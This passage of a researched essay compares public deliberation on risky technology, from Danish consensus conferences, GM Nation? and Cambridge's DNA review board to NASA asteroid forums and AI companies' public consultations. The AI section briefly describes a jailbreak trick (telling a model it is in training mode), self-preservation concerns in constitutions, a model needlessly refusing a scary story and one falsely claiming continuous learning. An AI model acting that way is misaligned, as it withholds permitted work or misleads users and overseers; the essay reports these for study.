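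The panel had found a weakness that a government could have hidden in a calculation. The panel might have missed it if the organisers had invited only economists, who made up nine of the 19 experts. Whoever chooses the experts can therefore influence the verdict without speaking to the panel.

How organisers frame the question also matters. The briefing material assumed that environmental economics would become more influential, which Blok thinks encouraged the panel to answer "yes, but" instead of "no". *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France*, which compares two conferences held in 1998, likewise found that how democratic a conference is depends heavily on the organisers' initial framing of the issue.

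Parliament's environmental policy group did not discuss the 2003 report. The coordinator called this lack of interest disappointing and unusual. Two years earlier, the government had committed itself to environmental economics under the slogan "more environment for money" and had set up an institute to practise it. Some of the economists were also unreceptive and complained afterwards that the citizens "would not listen". According to the coordinator, the citizens had lost respect for the economists because the economists would not listen to them.

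In 2011 the government dissolved the Board, which had run more than 20 consensus conferences since 1987. A private foundation took over its name and methods. The foundation can still organise conferences, but only as an outside body.

### Britain's GM Nation? debate

In 2003, Britain had to satisfy many more people, and they were much angrier. The "mad cow" crisis of the 1990s had damaged trust in official advice about food, and campaigners were destroying GM crops in field trials. In 2001, an official advisory commission recommended a public debate before the government decided whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. The government agreed and also commissioned separate reviews of the science and the economics.

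Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, describe the debate's design. An independent board, with members from all sides of the argument, oversaw it. In November 2002 the board held nine workshops, eight of them with people who weren't already involved in the issue, to find out what the public wanted to discuss. The main debate lasted from 3 June to 18 July 2003 and had three parts.

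- **Open meetings:** about 20,000 people attended, at six national events, about 40 regional ones and an estimated 600 or more local ones.
- **A website:** more than 24,000 people visited it to read about GM crops and give their opinions.
- **Recruited groups:** 77 people from a cross-section of the public met in ten small groups. They met twice, two weeks apart, and kept diaries of what they read and thought in between.

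Anyone could fill in a feedback form, on paper or online, and the board received 36,553. It used these, along with notes from the meetings and letters from the public, to write its report.

The budget was £500,000, according to the Open University's *The GM Nation? debate*. That is £25 for each person who attended a meeting, and the same money also had to cover the website, the workshops and the recruited groups. In an Open University recording, one organiser recalls having to fight for more time and for double the original budget. Michael Meacher, who was environment minister until 2003, says in the same recording that the government kept the debate cheap because it "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate". He was a prominent sceptic about GM crops, so his account of his colleagues' motives may not be impartial.

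### Who opposed GM crops?

The board reported that people were generally uneasy about GM and that few wanted farmers to start growing the crops soon. The strength of the opposition depended on whom the organisers asked.

| Source | People | How they took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback forms | 36,553 | Anyone could complete one | 54% never wanted GM crops grown in the UK |
| Recruited groups | 77 | Organisers sought a cross-section of the public | Preferred delay to a permanent ban |
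| National survey | 1,363 | Interviewers visited a representative sample at home | 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither |

The feedback percentage comes from GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, and the survey results come from Ipsos' *GM Food*. GMWatch campaigns against GM crops, but the Open University also gives the feedback figure as just over half. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the form asked about growing crops and the survey asked about food. But Rowe and colleagues also put the form's own attitude questions to the survey sample, and found that people in the debate were more negative than the public.

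Much of the public was still uneasy about GM food. In the survey, 85 per cent thought people didn't know enough about its long-term effects on health, and 79 per cent wanted organisations separate from government to regulate it. The debate had exaggerated outright opposition but correctly identified this unease.

The organisers hoped that the recruited groups would act as a control, showing whether a "silent majority" disagreed with the people at the open meetings. The groups totalled only 77 people, which is too few for this because the margin of error is about 11 percentage points at best. They also had two weeks to study the subject, so any difference between them and the open meetings could come from how they were recruited or from their studying.

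The panels were more useful for showing how people's opinions change. As members learned more, they became more convinced that GM technology could have medical benefits, but also more worried about its risks and less certain about its long-term effects on health. This gives officials reason to doubt that information will calm the public. It doesn't show whether the crops were dangerous, because people can become more worried about small risks as well as large ones.

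### The evaluation and the government's response

Rowe and colleagues were the debate's official evaluators, although they worked without payment and received the board's objectives only after the first workshop. They judged the debate against standards from academic research, the board's aims and what participants said they wanted. Participants mostly enjoyed the events and thought the organisers had run them fairly. But the evaluators concluded that the participants didn't represent the public well, that the organisers had too little time and money, and that the debate had only a minor influence on policy.

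The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee was harsher about the government. Its report *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003) called the debate "an opportunity missed" and blamed ministers for inadequate funding and an "absurdly tight deadline". The main evidence that the government had commissioned on GM crops (the science review, the economic review and the field trial results) came out too late to inform the 20,000 people who took part.

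The government had never said clearly what it would do with the result. According to Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, from the same evaluation team, it had pledged to take lay views into account alongside expert advice. In March 2003, however, Meacher told Parliament that ministers would judge the debate by the opportunities it gave people to understand the issues and make up their own minds, a standard the government could meet without changing any policy (Hansard, 2003).

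On 9 March 2004 the government approved one variety of GM maize in principle, with conditions (FoodNavigator, *UK agrees to GM crop, in principle*, 2004). The director of the environmental group Friends of the Earth said ministers had "shown two fingers to the British public". The government also said it would oppose GM beet and oilseed rape if farmers managed them as they had in the field trials. In those trials, the GM beet and rape fields supported less wildlife than conventional ones, while the GM maize fields supported more. The decisions therefore followed the trial results for each crop, and Rowe and colleagues found no clear input from the debate.

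Three weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, abandoned its plans to sell it in Britain. Times Higher Education (2004) reported that Bayer blamed government constraints for making the crop "economically non viable", and that the government no longer expected GM crops in the foreseeable future. Most people who had filled in a form got the result they wanted, at least for a time. Public hostility may have encouraged the government to impose tighter conditions, but it began long before the debate.

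### Why the results differed

How participants were selected explains much of the difference in the quality of the advice. Danish panel members were also volunteers, but the Board excluded anyone with a particular interest in the topic. The British meetings were open to everyone, so they attracted people who already had strong opinions. Campaigners have a right to be heard, and some know a great deal, but counting their feedback forms doesn't measure national opinion.

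Danish panels were also better able to think the issues through. They read a background paper, questioned experts twice and had to justify their conclusions to each other in writing. Most people in GM Nation? went to one meeting or filled in a form with 13 standard questions. A minister learns much more from reading which uses of a crop a panel would allow, under what conditions and why, than from reading that 54 per cent of people oppose it.

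The problem was how GM Nation? used its open meetings, not the number of participants in itself. It wanted them both to stimulate public interest and to measure public opinion, and self-selected crowds are much better at the first task. Denmark also held hundreds of local debates on biotechnology, but it used them to spread discussion and left the recommendations to small panels. The 77 people recruited for GM Nation? were closer to a Danish panel, but the board treated them mainly as a check on everyone else.

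But a better format doesn't guarantee influence. The Open University's *Consensus conferences* describes how Britain had already tried the Danish format in 1994, when a panel of 16, including a road sweeper and an airline pilot, considered plant biotechnology. That conference had no clear link to government policy either. In Denmark, the 2003 panel used the Board's usual method, yet Parliament's environmental group ignored the panel.

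Influence seems to have depended more on whether politicians were still undecided and had asked for advice. The Board had a formal connection to Parliament and chose topics that legislators were about to consider. When the government had already made up its mind, as with environmental economics, that connection made little difference. This is only a plausible explanation, because there are so few cases and the political cultures are so different. Joss's point about civil society could also explain some of the difference, because Danish legislators who ignored a panel may have had to answer to well-organised groups that had read its report.

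## Have lay people improved decisions about a dangerous technology?

In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, took the advice of a board of residents and added safeguards that were missing from the federal rules on genetic research. Nobody can show that these safeguards prevented an accident, because the research turned out to be much less dangerous than people feared. In 2014, NASA asked nearly 200 people in Phoenix and Boston about asteroids. They favoured the mission that NASA later chose, but they probably had little effect on the choice.

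### The scientists' own rules

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating recombinant DNA, and copy it inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so some researchers worried that an escaped strain might carry a toxin or a cancer virus's genes into people. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments.

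In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, issued guidelines based on this principle. The guidelines gave each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment (Talbot, 1983, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*).

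- **Physical containment** ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory with careful habits, to P4, a sealed one. A P3 laboratory restricted entry and kept its air pressure low, so that air flowed in and not out.
- **Biological containment** relied on bacteria that survive poorly outside the laboratory. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain. EK2 was a weakened strain, in which no more than one cell in 100 million should be able to keep the new DNA going in natural conditions. EK3 was an EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals.

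The scientists at Asilomar held back their research before anyone had been hurt, which is evidence that experts don't always overlook harm from their own work. But the scientists also set the meeting's agenda, which left out biological weapons. And NIH could enforce its guidelines only on laboratories it funded.

### The Cambridge review board

In 1976, Harvard planned to convert part of a building into a P3 laboratory. Some of its own biologists objected, and a local newspaper ran the story under the headline "Biohazards at Harvard". Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park, was happy to hold public hearings. According to Cambridge Day, councillor Saundra Graham said that politicians "known to make crazy decisions" now had to settle a scientific question.

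On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the research and recommend a policy.

The board had eight members according to Time's *Doomsday*, or seven according to Cambridge Day. They included a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a physician and a scholar of urban development. The chairman, Daniel Hayes, was a former mayor. None of the members had done biological research. The city appointed them, so they weren't a random sample of residents, and the physician and the former mayor weren't typical residents.

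They met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury, hearing scientists on both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. A Danish consensus conference gives its panel far less time. Researchers also lobbied the public from counters in the street and showed city representatives around their laboratories.

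The board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. Vellucci still wanted a total ban. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci's amendment failed and that he then joined the other eight councillors in approving the board's proposals. The council had split 5 to 4 over a temporary moratorium, and seven months later it voted 9 to 0 for permanent rules. The two votes were on different questions, but the second suggests that the board's work helped opponents accept a decision they had argued against.

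### What the board added

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) lists the board's additions to the federal guidelines.

| Requirement | Problem it could catch or prevent |
|---|---|
| A written safety manual, and training for all laboratory staff | Accidents by people who don't know the procedures |
| A technician and an outside community member on each institution's biohazards committee | Faults that senior scientists miss or would rather not discuss |
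| At least EK2 bacteria in every P3 experiment | Survival of an organism that escapes |
| Tests of the bacteria for purity and antibiotic resistance | Use of the wrong strain, or infections that common drugs can't treat |
| Attempts to monitor workers for the bacteria, including in their gut | An escape that nobody has noticed |
| Investigation and reporting of unusual illnesses among workers | The first signs of an outbreak |

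The ordinance also made the guidelines binding on every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review all proposals, visit laboratories and set up a way for staff to report violations. Breaking the rules carried a fine of $200 a day, roughly $1,000 in today's money, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. The city banned experiments that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment.

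The universities had not been required to adopt these safeguards before. The case that the Cambridge board improved safety is stronger than the case for the Danish panels or GM Nation?, because people can compare the ordinance with the federal rules and see what changed.

It is less clear whether lay people thought of the safeguards themselves. Some of the scientists who testified opposed the research and may have suggested several of them. The board did ask practical questions that the scientists had treated as secondary, such as who would notice if a technician fell ill. Having a nurse and a physician as members may have helped. The board doesn't seem to have discovered any biological facts that the experts didn't know.

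The board also brought different values to the decision. It gave more weight to laboratory workers and neighbours, who would be the first to suffer from an escape, and wanted people outside the universities to check the precautions. The National Library of Medicine notes that Cambridge went beyond NIH by giving technicians seats and making safety training compulsory.

### Did Cambridge become safer?

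Cambridge Day reports that no known public health crisis has been linked to recombinant DNA research, in Cambridge or anywhere else. Laboratories in cities without Cambridge's extra rules had the same record, so the record does not show that the rules prevented harm. NIH began relaxing its own guidelines in January 1979, as scientists became less worried about the risks.

Even if the danger had been somewhat greater, one city's record would be weak evidence of whether the board's additions to the federal rules reduced it. Suppose the federal rules alone left a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in Cambridge over several decades, and the board's additions halved that chance. The chance of no serious accident would then have risen only from 99 to 99.5 per cent.

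The board may also have overlooked the more serious danger, deliberate misuse. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidental release and "completely ignored" bioterrorism. Monitoring a technician's gut bacteria would not stop someone from making a pathogen on purpose. The scientists at Asilomar had left out the same danger, so adding lay people did not correct the omission.

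The rules didn't drive the industry away. When the biotechnology firm Biogen announced plans for a Cambridge plant in 1980, the council revived the review board to study commercial manufacture (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using*). In 1981 the council extended its rules to private industry. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* describes Vellucci demanding that laboratories be "totally and completely free" of rodents and insects. Hayes objected that nobody could eliminate every insect. He had no scientific training either, but after months of hearings he could tell whether a rule was workable.

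Biogen opened its Cambridge laboratory in the early 1980s, and Vellucci came to the ribbon-cutting. According to *From Controversy to Cure*, he said the technology no longer frightened him, as long as it paid taxes. Today 130 biotechnology companies hold permits for biological research in the city. Sam Lipson, who chairs the committee that enforces the rules, says that clear local oversight helped attract Biogen. His role means he is not a neutral judge, and the company had another reason to choose Cambridge, since one of its founders, Phillip Sharp, worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The safest conclusion is that strict, predictable rules did not prevent rapid growth.

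### What the comparison with Asilomar can prove

The lay board in Cambridge produced stricter rules by adding to the federal guidelines, which had grown out of the experts' work at Asilomar. Comparing Cambridge with Asilomar therefore shows what lay people contributed after experts had done most of the technical work, but it can't show how well they would have done alone.

It does show that a small group of non-scientists could learn enough about a difficult subject to make specific, workable recommendations. They didn't panic, even though their mayor was warning that a "Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. They also found gaps in the monitoring and enforcement provisions of the scientists' rules.

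The comparison can't show that lay people are good at recognising a dangerous technology. The board approved research that turned out to be fairly safe. The scientists who supported it had better data and, according to Cambridge Day, a more polished argument, so the board might have approved the research even if they had been wrong. A fair test would need several technologies, some of them harmful, and similar cities with and without a board. Cambridge was also unusual in having two leading universities and eminent scientists willing to argue against their colleagues in public.

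The comparison also can't separate the board's influence from that of wider public concern. According to Cambridge Day, eight other cities and two states passed their own laws on DNA research. In 1978 the US health secretary ordered NIH to add members of the public to the scientific committee that oversaw its guidelines. Cambridge may have encouraged these changes, but the same public concern could have produced them anyway.

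### NASA's asteroid forums

Asteroids are a natural danger, but stopping one might require a dangerous technology, such as a nuclear explosive in space. In 2013 NASA announced its Asteroid Initiative. One part aimed to find every asteroid that threatened people and work out how to respond. The other, the Asteroid Redirect Mission, would bring an asteroid or a piece of one into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to study.

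NASA asked outsiders for ideas, including ways to involve the public. The Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST) network, founded in 2010 by universities, science museums and policy researchers, offered to run forums for less than $200,000. *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* (Farooque and Kessler, 2023) is an insider account, since Farooque coordinated ECAST and Kessler ran NASA's side of the project.

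The forums took place in Phoenix on 8 November 2014 and in Boston a week later. *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) reports that 286 people applied in Phoenix and 180 in Boston, after ECAST advertised through the press, social media and Craigslist. The organisers chose participants to match each state's population and gave low priority to space enthusiasts. In Phoenix 98 people attended, and in Boston 88 did. Each received $100.

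Selection could only partly correct the imbalance among applicants. About 15 per cent of Arizona's population had not finished high school, compared with 1 per cent of applicants, and this group remained under-represented in both cities. Participants came mainly to learn about NASA's future missions, so they were probably more interested in space than their neighbours.

The day began with a planetarium show. Participants then sat at tables of six to eight, each with a trained facilitator, for four sessions. In each session they watched a video, discussed the options, asked NASA experts questions and voted.

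| Session | Choice | Most popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Keep current telescopes, add more on the ground or put them in space | Space telescopes, with 88% |
| Defence | How to respond to ten asteroid threats of varying size, likelihood and warning time | A nuclear explosion, closely followed by ramming the asteroid and by civil defence |
| Redirect mission | Capture a small asteroid whole (option A) or take a boulder from a large one (option B) | Option B, with 76% |
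| Mars | Orbit the planet, land briefly or settle permanently | Orbit, with 48% |

### What the participants contributed

The participants raised problems that the organisers had not mentioned, though they had no new facts about asteroids. Farooque says that they named twice as many plausible difficulties in governing planetary defence as were listed in the background papers. People at one table worried that a country might divert a shared satellite to its own purposes. They proposed a non-profit international agency with its own experts and a board drawn from several countries. One person at the table disagreed and wanted NASA to act alone.

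The forums revealed more about values. Many participants would accept a nuclear explosion only if an asteroid was likely to devastate a continent or worse, and a few refused even then. David Gamez, who took part in Phoenix, hesitated because of radioactive fallout until the seven other people at his table persuaded him. His worry was partly factual, because the danger from fallout depends on how far from Earth the explosion happens, so an expert's answer would have been a better reason to change his mind than pressure from the group.

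Participants also distrusted private companies with planetary defence. Sue Hakala, another Phoenix participant, recalled that every table wanted NASA to do the job, because a company could ask the world, "how much is it worth to you?" The votes differed slightly from her memory, as Tomblin and colleagues found that participants preferred an international partnership to NASA acting alone. In the first session most wanted the United States to lead it, but after discussing possible impacts they more often chose a consortium that simply included NASA.

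On the redirect mission, the participants' main contribution was support for option B. They liked it because it would let NASA choose its target more carefully, build on proven technology and learn more about planetary defence. These were sensible reasons, but NASA's experts already knew them. Option B won 91 per cent of the votes in Boston and 62 per cent in Phoenix, a gap much too large to be chance. The overall majority of about 3 to 1 therefore partly reflects which two cities ECAST chose, and Tomblin and colleagues warn against applying the results to the whole country.

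### Did the forums change NASA's choice?

NASA received the preliminary results in early December 2014 and chose option B in March 2015. ECAST (2015) pointed out that this was "the same mission that forum participants favored by a wide margin". The results arrived early enough to influence the choice, but NASA might have chosen option B anyway.

The two best-placed witnesses give only modest support to the idea that the public influenced NASA's decision. Kessler says his team understood that the results were "not a part of the final decision criteria", although NASA's leaders did ask for a summary. Lindley Johnson, the agency's planetary defence officer, says NASA was struggling to decide, and that public support wasn't the deciding factor but was "maybe what pushed it over the threshold". He also says he had expected participants to choose option B because it was the logical choice. Public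 agreement can make an official more confident in what he already believes, but it gives him little reason to change his mind. Both men were speaking eight years later about a project they had reason to remember fondly.

The outside evidence doesn't settle whether the forums affected the decision. For *Creatively interpreting policy to move science forward*, Torres and Fowler (2022) interviewed 12 people from NASA and ECAST about how the forums came about, but deliberately left that question open. Some interviewees said NASA's communications staff had feared the public might ask for something quite different from what the agency had already agreed with Congress and the White House.

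That fear may have limited what participants could decide. Kessler wanted them to discuss how to capture an asteroid, not whether to, at a time when scientists were divided over the mission's merits. Cowing (2015) complained in *NASA Pays For Decision Making Advice On A Decision It Already Made* that participants saw only NASA's material and none of the case against the mission. He first wrote that the results had arrived too late to matter, then added that NASA had received some of them before choosing between the options. His main objection still holds, because participants never voted on whether to fly the mission. One participant remarked that "NASA wants us to select Option B", although most considered the information unbiased.

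The government cancelled the initiative in 2017 and the mission never flew, so even a decisive vote for option B would not have made anyone safer. NASA has since done other things that participants favoured, but each has a more likely explanation than the participants' views.

- NASA opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. Its inspector general had already criticised the management of its asteroid work in September 2014, two months before the forums.
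- It is building a space telescope to find dangerous asteroids. Scientists had first proposed that telescope in 2006.
- In September 2022 it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit. Participants had supported this method, but they chose nuclear explosions slightly more often.

The forums may have made NASA's staff more confident about such work. Johnson recalls that participants were disappointed the agency wasn't already doing more, and says the forums were the only time in 40 years of government service that he had talked directly with the public. Kessler attributes the forums to an unusual combination of a budget, senior support and a mandate to work with outsiders. NASA has not held any since, so nobody knows what it would do if the public and its experts preferred different options.

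## What happened when AI companies asked the public?

Between 2022 and 2025, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI asked large groups of people what they wanted from AI or how it should behave. The answers shaped one experimental model and led to a few changes in the rules for commercial ones. The companies mostly measured bias, helpfulness and agreement. Their closest measure of safety was how harmless raters found the experimental model, and those ratings showed no clear improvement.

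| Exercise | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Discuss harassment in small groups |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | Propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them |
| Meta's two forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time | Discuss how chatbots should treat their users |
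| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rank a chatbot's possible answers |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | Tell an AI interviewer their hopes and fears |

### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles called a constitution. A model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers use many such choices to train a third model to score answers, and Claude learns to give answers that score well. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the private choices of paid raters, which developers had relied on before.

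Anthropic's staff wrote Claude's 2023 constitution themselves, borrowing from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. To see what the public would write, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting model as the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

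The 1,002 participants resembled American adults in age, gender, income and region. They used the Polis website, where they had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The participants probably knew more about AI than most Americans did. Organisers accepted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. Trial runs without this filter had produced a lot of nonsense. Huang and colleagues thought the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having read about generative AI and discussed it. The organisers also couldn't balance the sample by race, because the survey company didn't track it.

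### From votes to principles

The researchers turned the public's statements into a constitution in four steps.

1. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and statements it considered irrelevant or impossible to carry out, which left 275. One that it removed asked the AI to report illegal activity.
2. The researchers ranked the rest by Polis's score for agreement across groups. They kept the top statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.
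3. They merged statements that made similar points. Three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination became one.
4. They reworded each statement as an instruction to the grader, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The finished constitution had 75 principles. The researchers had a reason for each step, but each step gave them some influence over the result. They copied the length of Anthropic's constitution because they knew that training worked with a document of that size, regardless of how many principles the public wanted. They also merged duplicates, so an idea counted once however many people had raised it. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* says the company isn't sure it made the right choice about duplicates.

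The cut-off was also less precise than it looks. Each statement received no more than about 140 votes on average, split between two opinion groups, so a few different voters could have moved a borderline statement above or below it.

The researchers also had influence before voting began, because they supplied 21 starter statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think these made little difference because only the first voters were likely to see them. But at least nine of the 21 appear in the public's constitution in the same or nearly the same words, including five of the seven based on Anthropic's. Participants voted for them in large numbers, so the support was real. Still, some of the overlap between the two constitutions, which Huang and colleagues put at roughly half the concepts, came from Anthropic's own suggestions.

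*Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that this process involves a kind of majority rule. But a statement needed more than a simple majority, because Polis multiplies the rates of agreement in the two groups and the cut-off was 0.723. A statement could pass with about 85 per cent support in both groups, or with complete support in one and 72 per cent in the other. This protected the smaller group from being overruled by the larger one, but it did not protect people who were a small minority within both groups.

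It also removed the questions on which people disagreed. One statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare, and neither passed. The researchers also left it to the model to resolve conflicts between accepted principles, for example when the most helpful answer would invade someone's privacy. They didn't ask participants to choose between competing values, though that is where lay citizens have the best claim to a say.

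### Safety principles in the two constitutions

Participants cared more than Anthropic's staff about objectivity and about making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. They also tended to describe what it should do, while the staff had focused on what it should avoid.

The two lists also differ in a way that matters more for safety. About 15 of Anthropic's 58 principles address the danger that an AI system might pursue its own interests. Under these principles, the grader should favor answers that show less desire for power, less concern with self-preservation and self-replication, and a preference for human control. The public's list has principles against ruling humans and threatening humanity, but none about self-preservation or self-replication. The principle about threatening humanity came partly from one of the researchers' starter statements.

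One would expect this from a vote without expert evidence. Specialists worry about self-preservation because a system with almost any goal might resist being switched off, but that idea is unlikely to occur to someone who has only used a chatbot. A Danish consensus conference would have let the panel hear the argument and question it.

Participants contributed one safeguard that Anthropic's list lacked. They wanted a model that is "not easily led astray" by tricks, such as a user telling the model it is in training mode and the rules don't count. Developers call these tricks jailbreaks, and attackers use them to get dangerous help. Anthropic already knew about jailbreaks, but the principle was a sensible addition. Another of the public's principles favours answers that go along with questions "without filter", which could make dangerous help easier to get.

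### Comparing the two models

Anthropic trained two small models on the same data, with the same settings and number of steps, and changed only the constitution. This comparison is much better controlled than the Cambridge and NASA cases, because nobody could rerun Cambridge's history without its review board or NASA's choice without the forums.

| Test | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
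|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The public's constitution didn't make the model less capable. For the two ratings, people talked to two models at once and chose the answers they preferred. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. A lead of 22 points means that raters would choose the higher-scoring model about 53 times in 100.

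It isn't certain which model that lead favours. Huang and colleagues discuss the figures as harmlessness scores, which would make the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly safer, but they label the same figures "Harmfulness" in their table, which would reverse the result. They call the difference "only just statistically significant", and Anthropic's earlier report found no significant difference. The change of constitution probably had little effect on how harmless people found the model.

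The bias result is clearer. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. A question might describe two job applicants, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and ask which was less competent without giving evidence. An unbiased model replies that it can't tell. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias in every category, with one of the largest improvements on disability. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small.

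Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* cites this result to show that public input "can make a model better" as well as more legitimate. The experiment supports her on bias, but it shows only that different principles produced a less biased model. Anthropic's staff could have written those principles themselves, although they had not written one about disability, as the public did.

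Some principles had effects that participants probably didn't intend. Because one principle favoured the answer that is "least scary", the model refused to write a scary story. Another favoured answers that show learning from mistakes. When a researcher asked the model whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and said it learned continuously. This was misleading, because the model does not learn from its conversations. The model with Anthropic's constitution correctly answered that it could not.

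The emphasis on objectivity worked better when the model trained on the public's principles faced questions of fact. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to take a view. On political opinion surveys, however, it refused to answer more often than the other model, so its responses were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans in every political group.

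None of these tests directly checks whether a model obeys its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow individual principles. So if the public had written a good rule against helping to build weapons, the experiment could not have shown that the rule worked.

Both models were experimental, but the exercise had one known effect on a product. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, the exercise led to an added principle on respect for disability rights. In a policy memo, Anthropic claims that the benefits of the exercise are greater representation, accountability and transparency. These mostly concern rights and legitimacy.

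### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI began by paying other people to design consultations. In 2023 it chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to build prototypes for its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support", but it led to a permanent team called Collective Alignment. Teddy Lee, who works on the team, described its work as adapting models to different places and contexts, according to a transcript on SayIt.

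The team's best-documented project concerns the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI states how its models should behave. OpenAI was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people in February 2025, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger effort that August. Roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries took part in the larger effort, about a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language.

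OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, with four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers and explained why. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Model Spec. A reasoning model, which OpenAI called the Model Spec Ranker, then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. Where the two rankings differed, OpenAI looked for a change to the Spec that would bring them closer.

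An advantage of this method over voting on principles is that concrete examples bring out disagreements. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot should be respectful, but people may disagree about whether a particular joke is respectful.

People agreed with the ranker about 80 per cent of the time. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, a random ranking would have agreed about half the time. The figure also depends on how the ranker applied the Spec, which is vague. OpenAI had already trained the ranker on human preferences, which may partly explain the agreement, regardless of the Spec's content. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and a different set could have produced a different percentage.

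Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model suggested new wording and tested whether it improved the match with participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. Unlike the automated method, the researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read the responses of a million people.

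### Which preferences OpenAI adopted

OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, product plans and risks that could not be seen in individual examples. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises three of the decisions.

| Preference | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience | Adopted | The existing wording was ambiguous |
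| More political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | It could allow political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and product development |

The change that OpenAI adopted clarified a rule it already had. Participants had much less influence when they wanted OpenAI to change its mind. The company says that the more fundamental a rule is, the less likely public input is to change it.

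OpenAI was more cautious than the participants about tailored political content, and its reasoning is persuasive. Someone ranking answers sees a single request, such as a leaflet aimed at young parents, and may find nothing wrong with it. The danger comes when a campaign sends millions of voters different messages, each designed to exploit the recipient's fears. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each example without weighing such trade-offs. It says its rules for political campaigns still prohibit individualised messages, even when a person reviews them first.

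OpenAI's record on persuasion is mixed. Four months before OpenAI published the survey, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would stop testing its models for the risk of persuasion or manipulation before releasing them. It planned to rely instead on its terms of service and on monitoring for misuse. A company can reasonably ban a dangerous use without testing for it, but it then knows less about how dangerous that use is. An independent panel could have asked OpenAI to justify both decisions together, but survey participants could only rank the answers in front of them.

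OpenAI did not show its final proposals to the participants, so nobody checked whether it had understood them correctly. It admits that the process may not seem legitimate because its many automated steps are hard for people to interpret. OpenAI has since described collective alignment as a continuing investment that should "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, though for now the company decides which of the public's wishes to follow.

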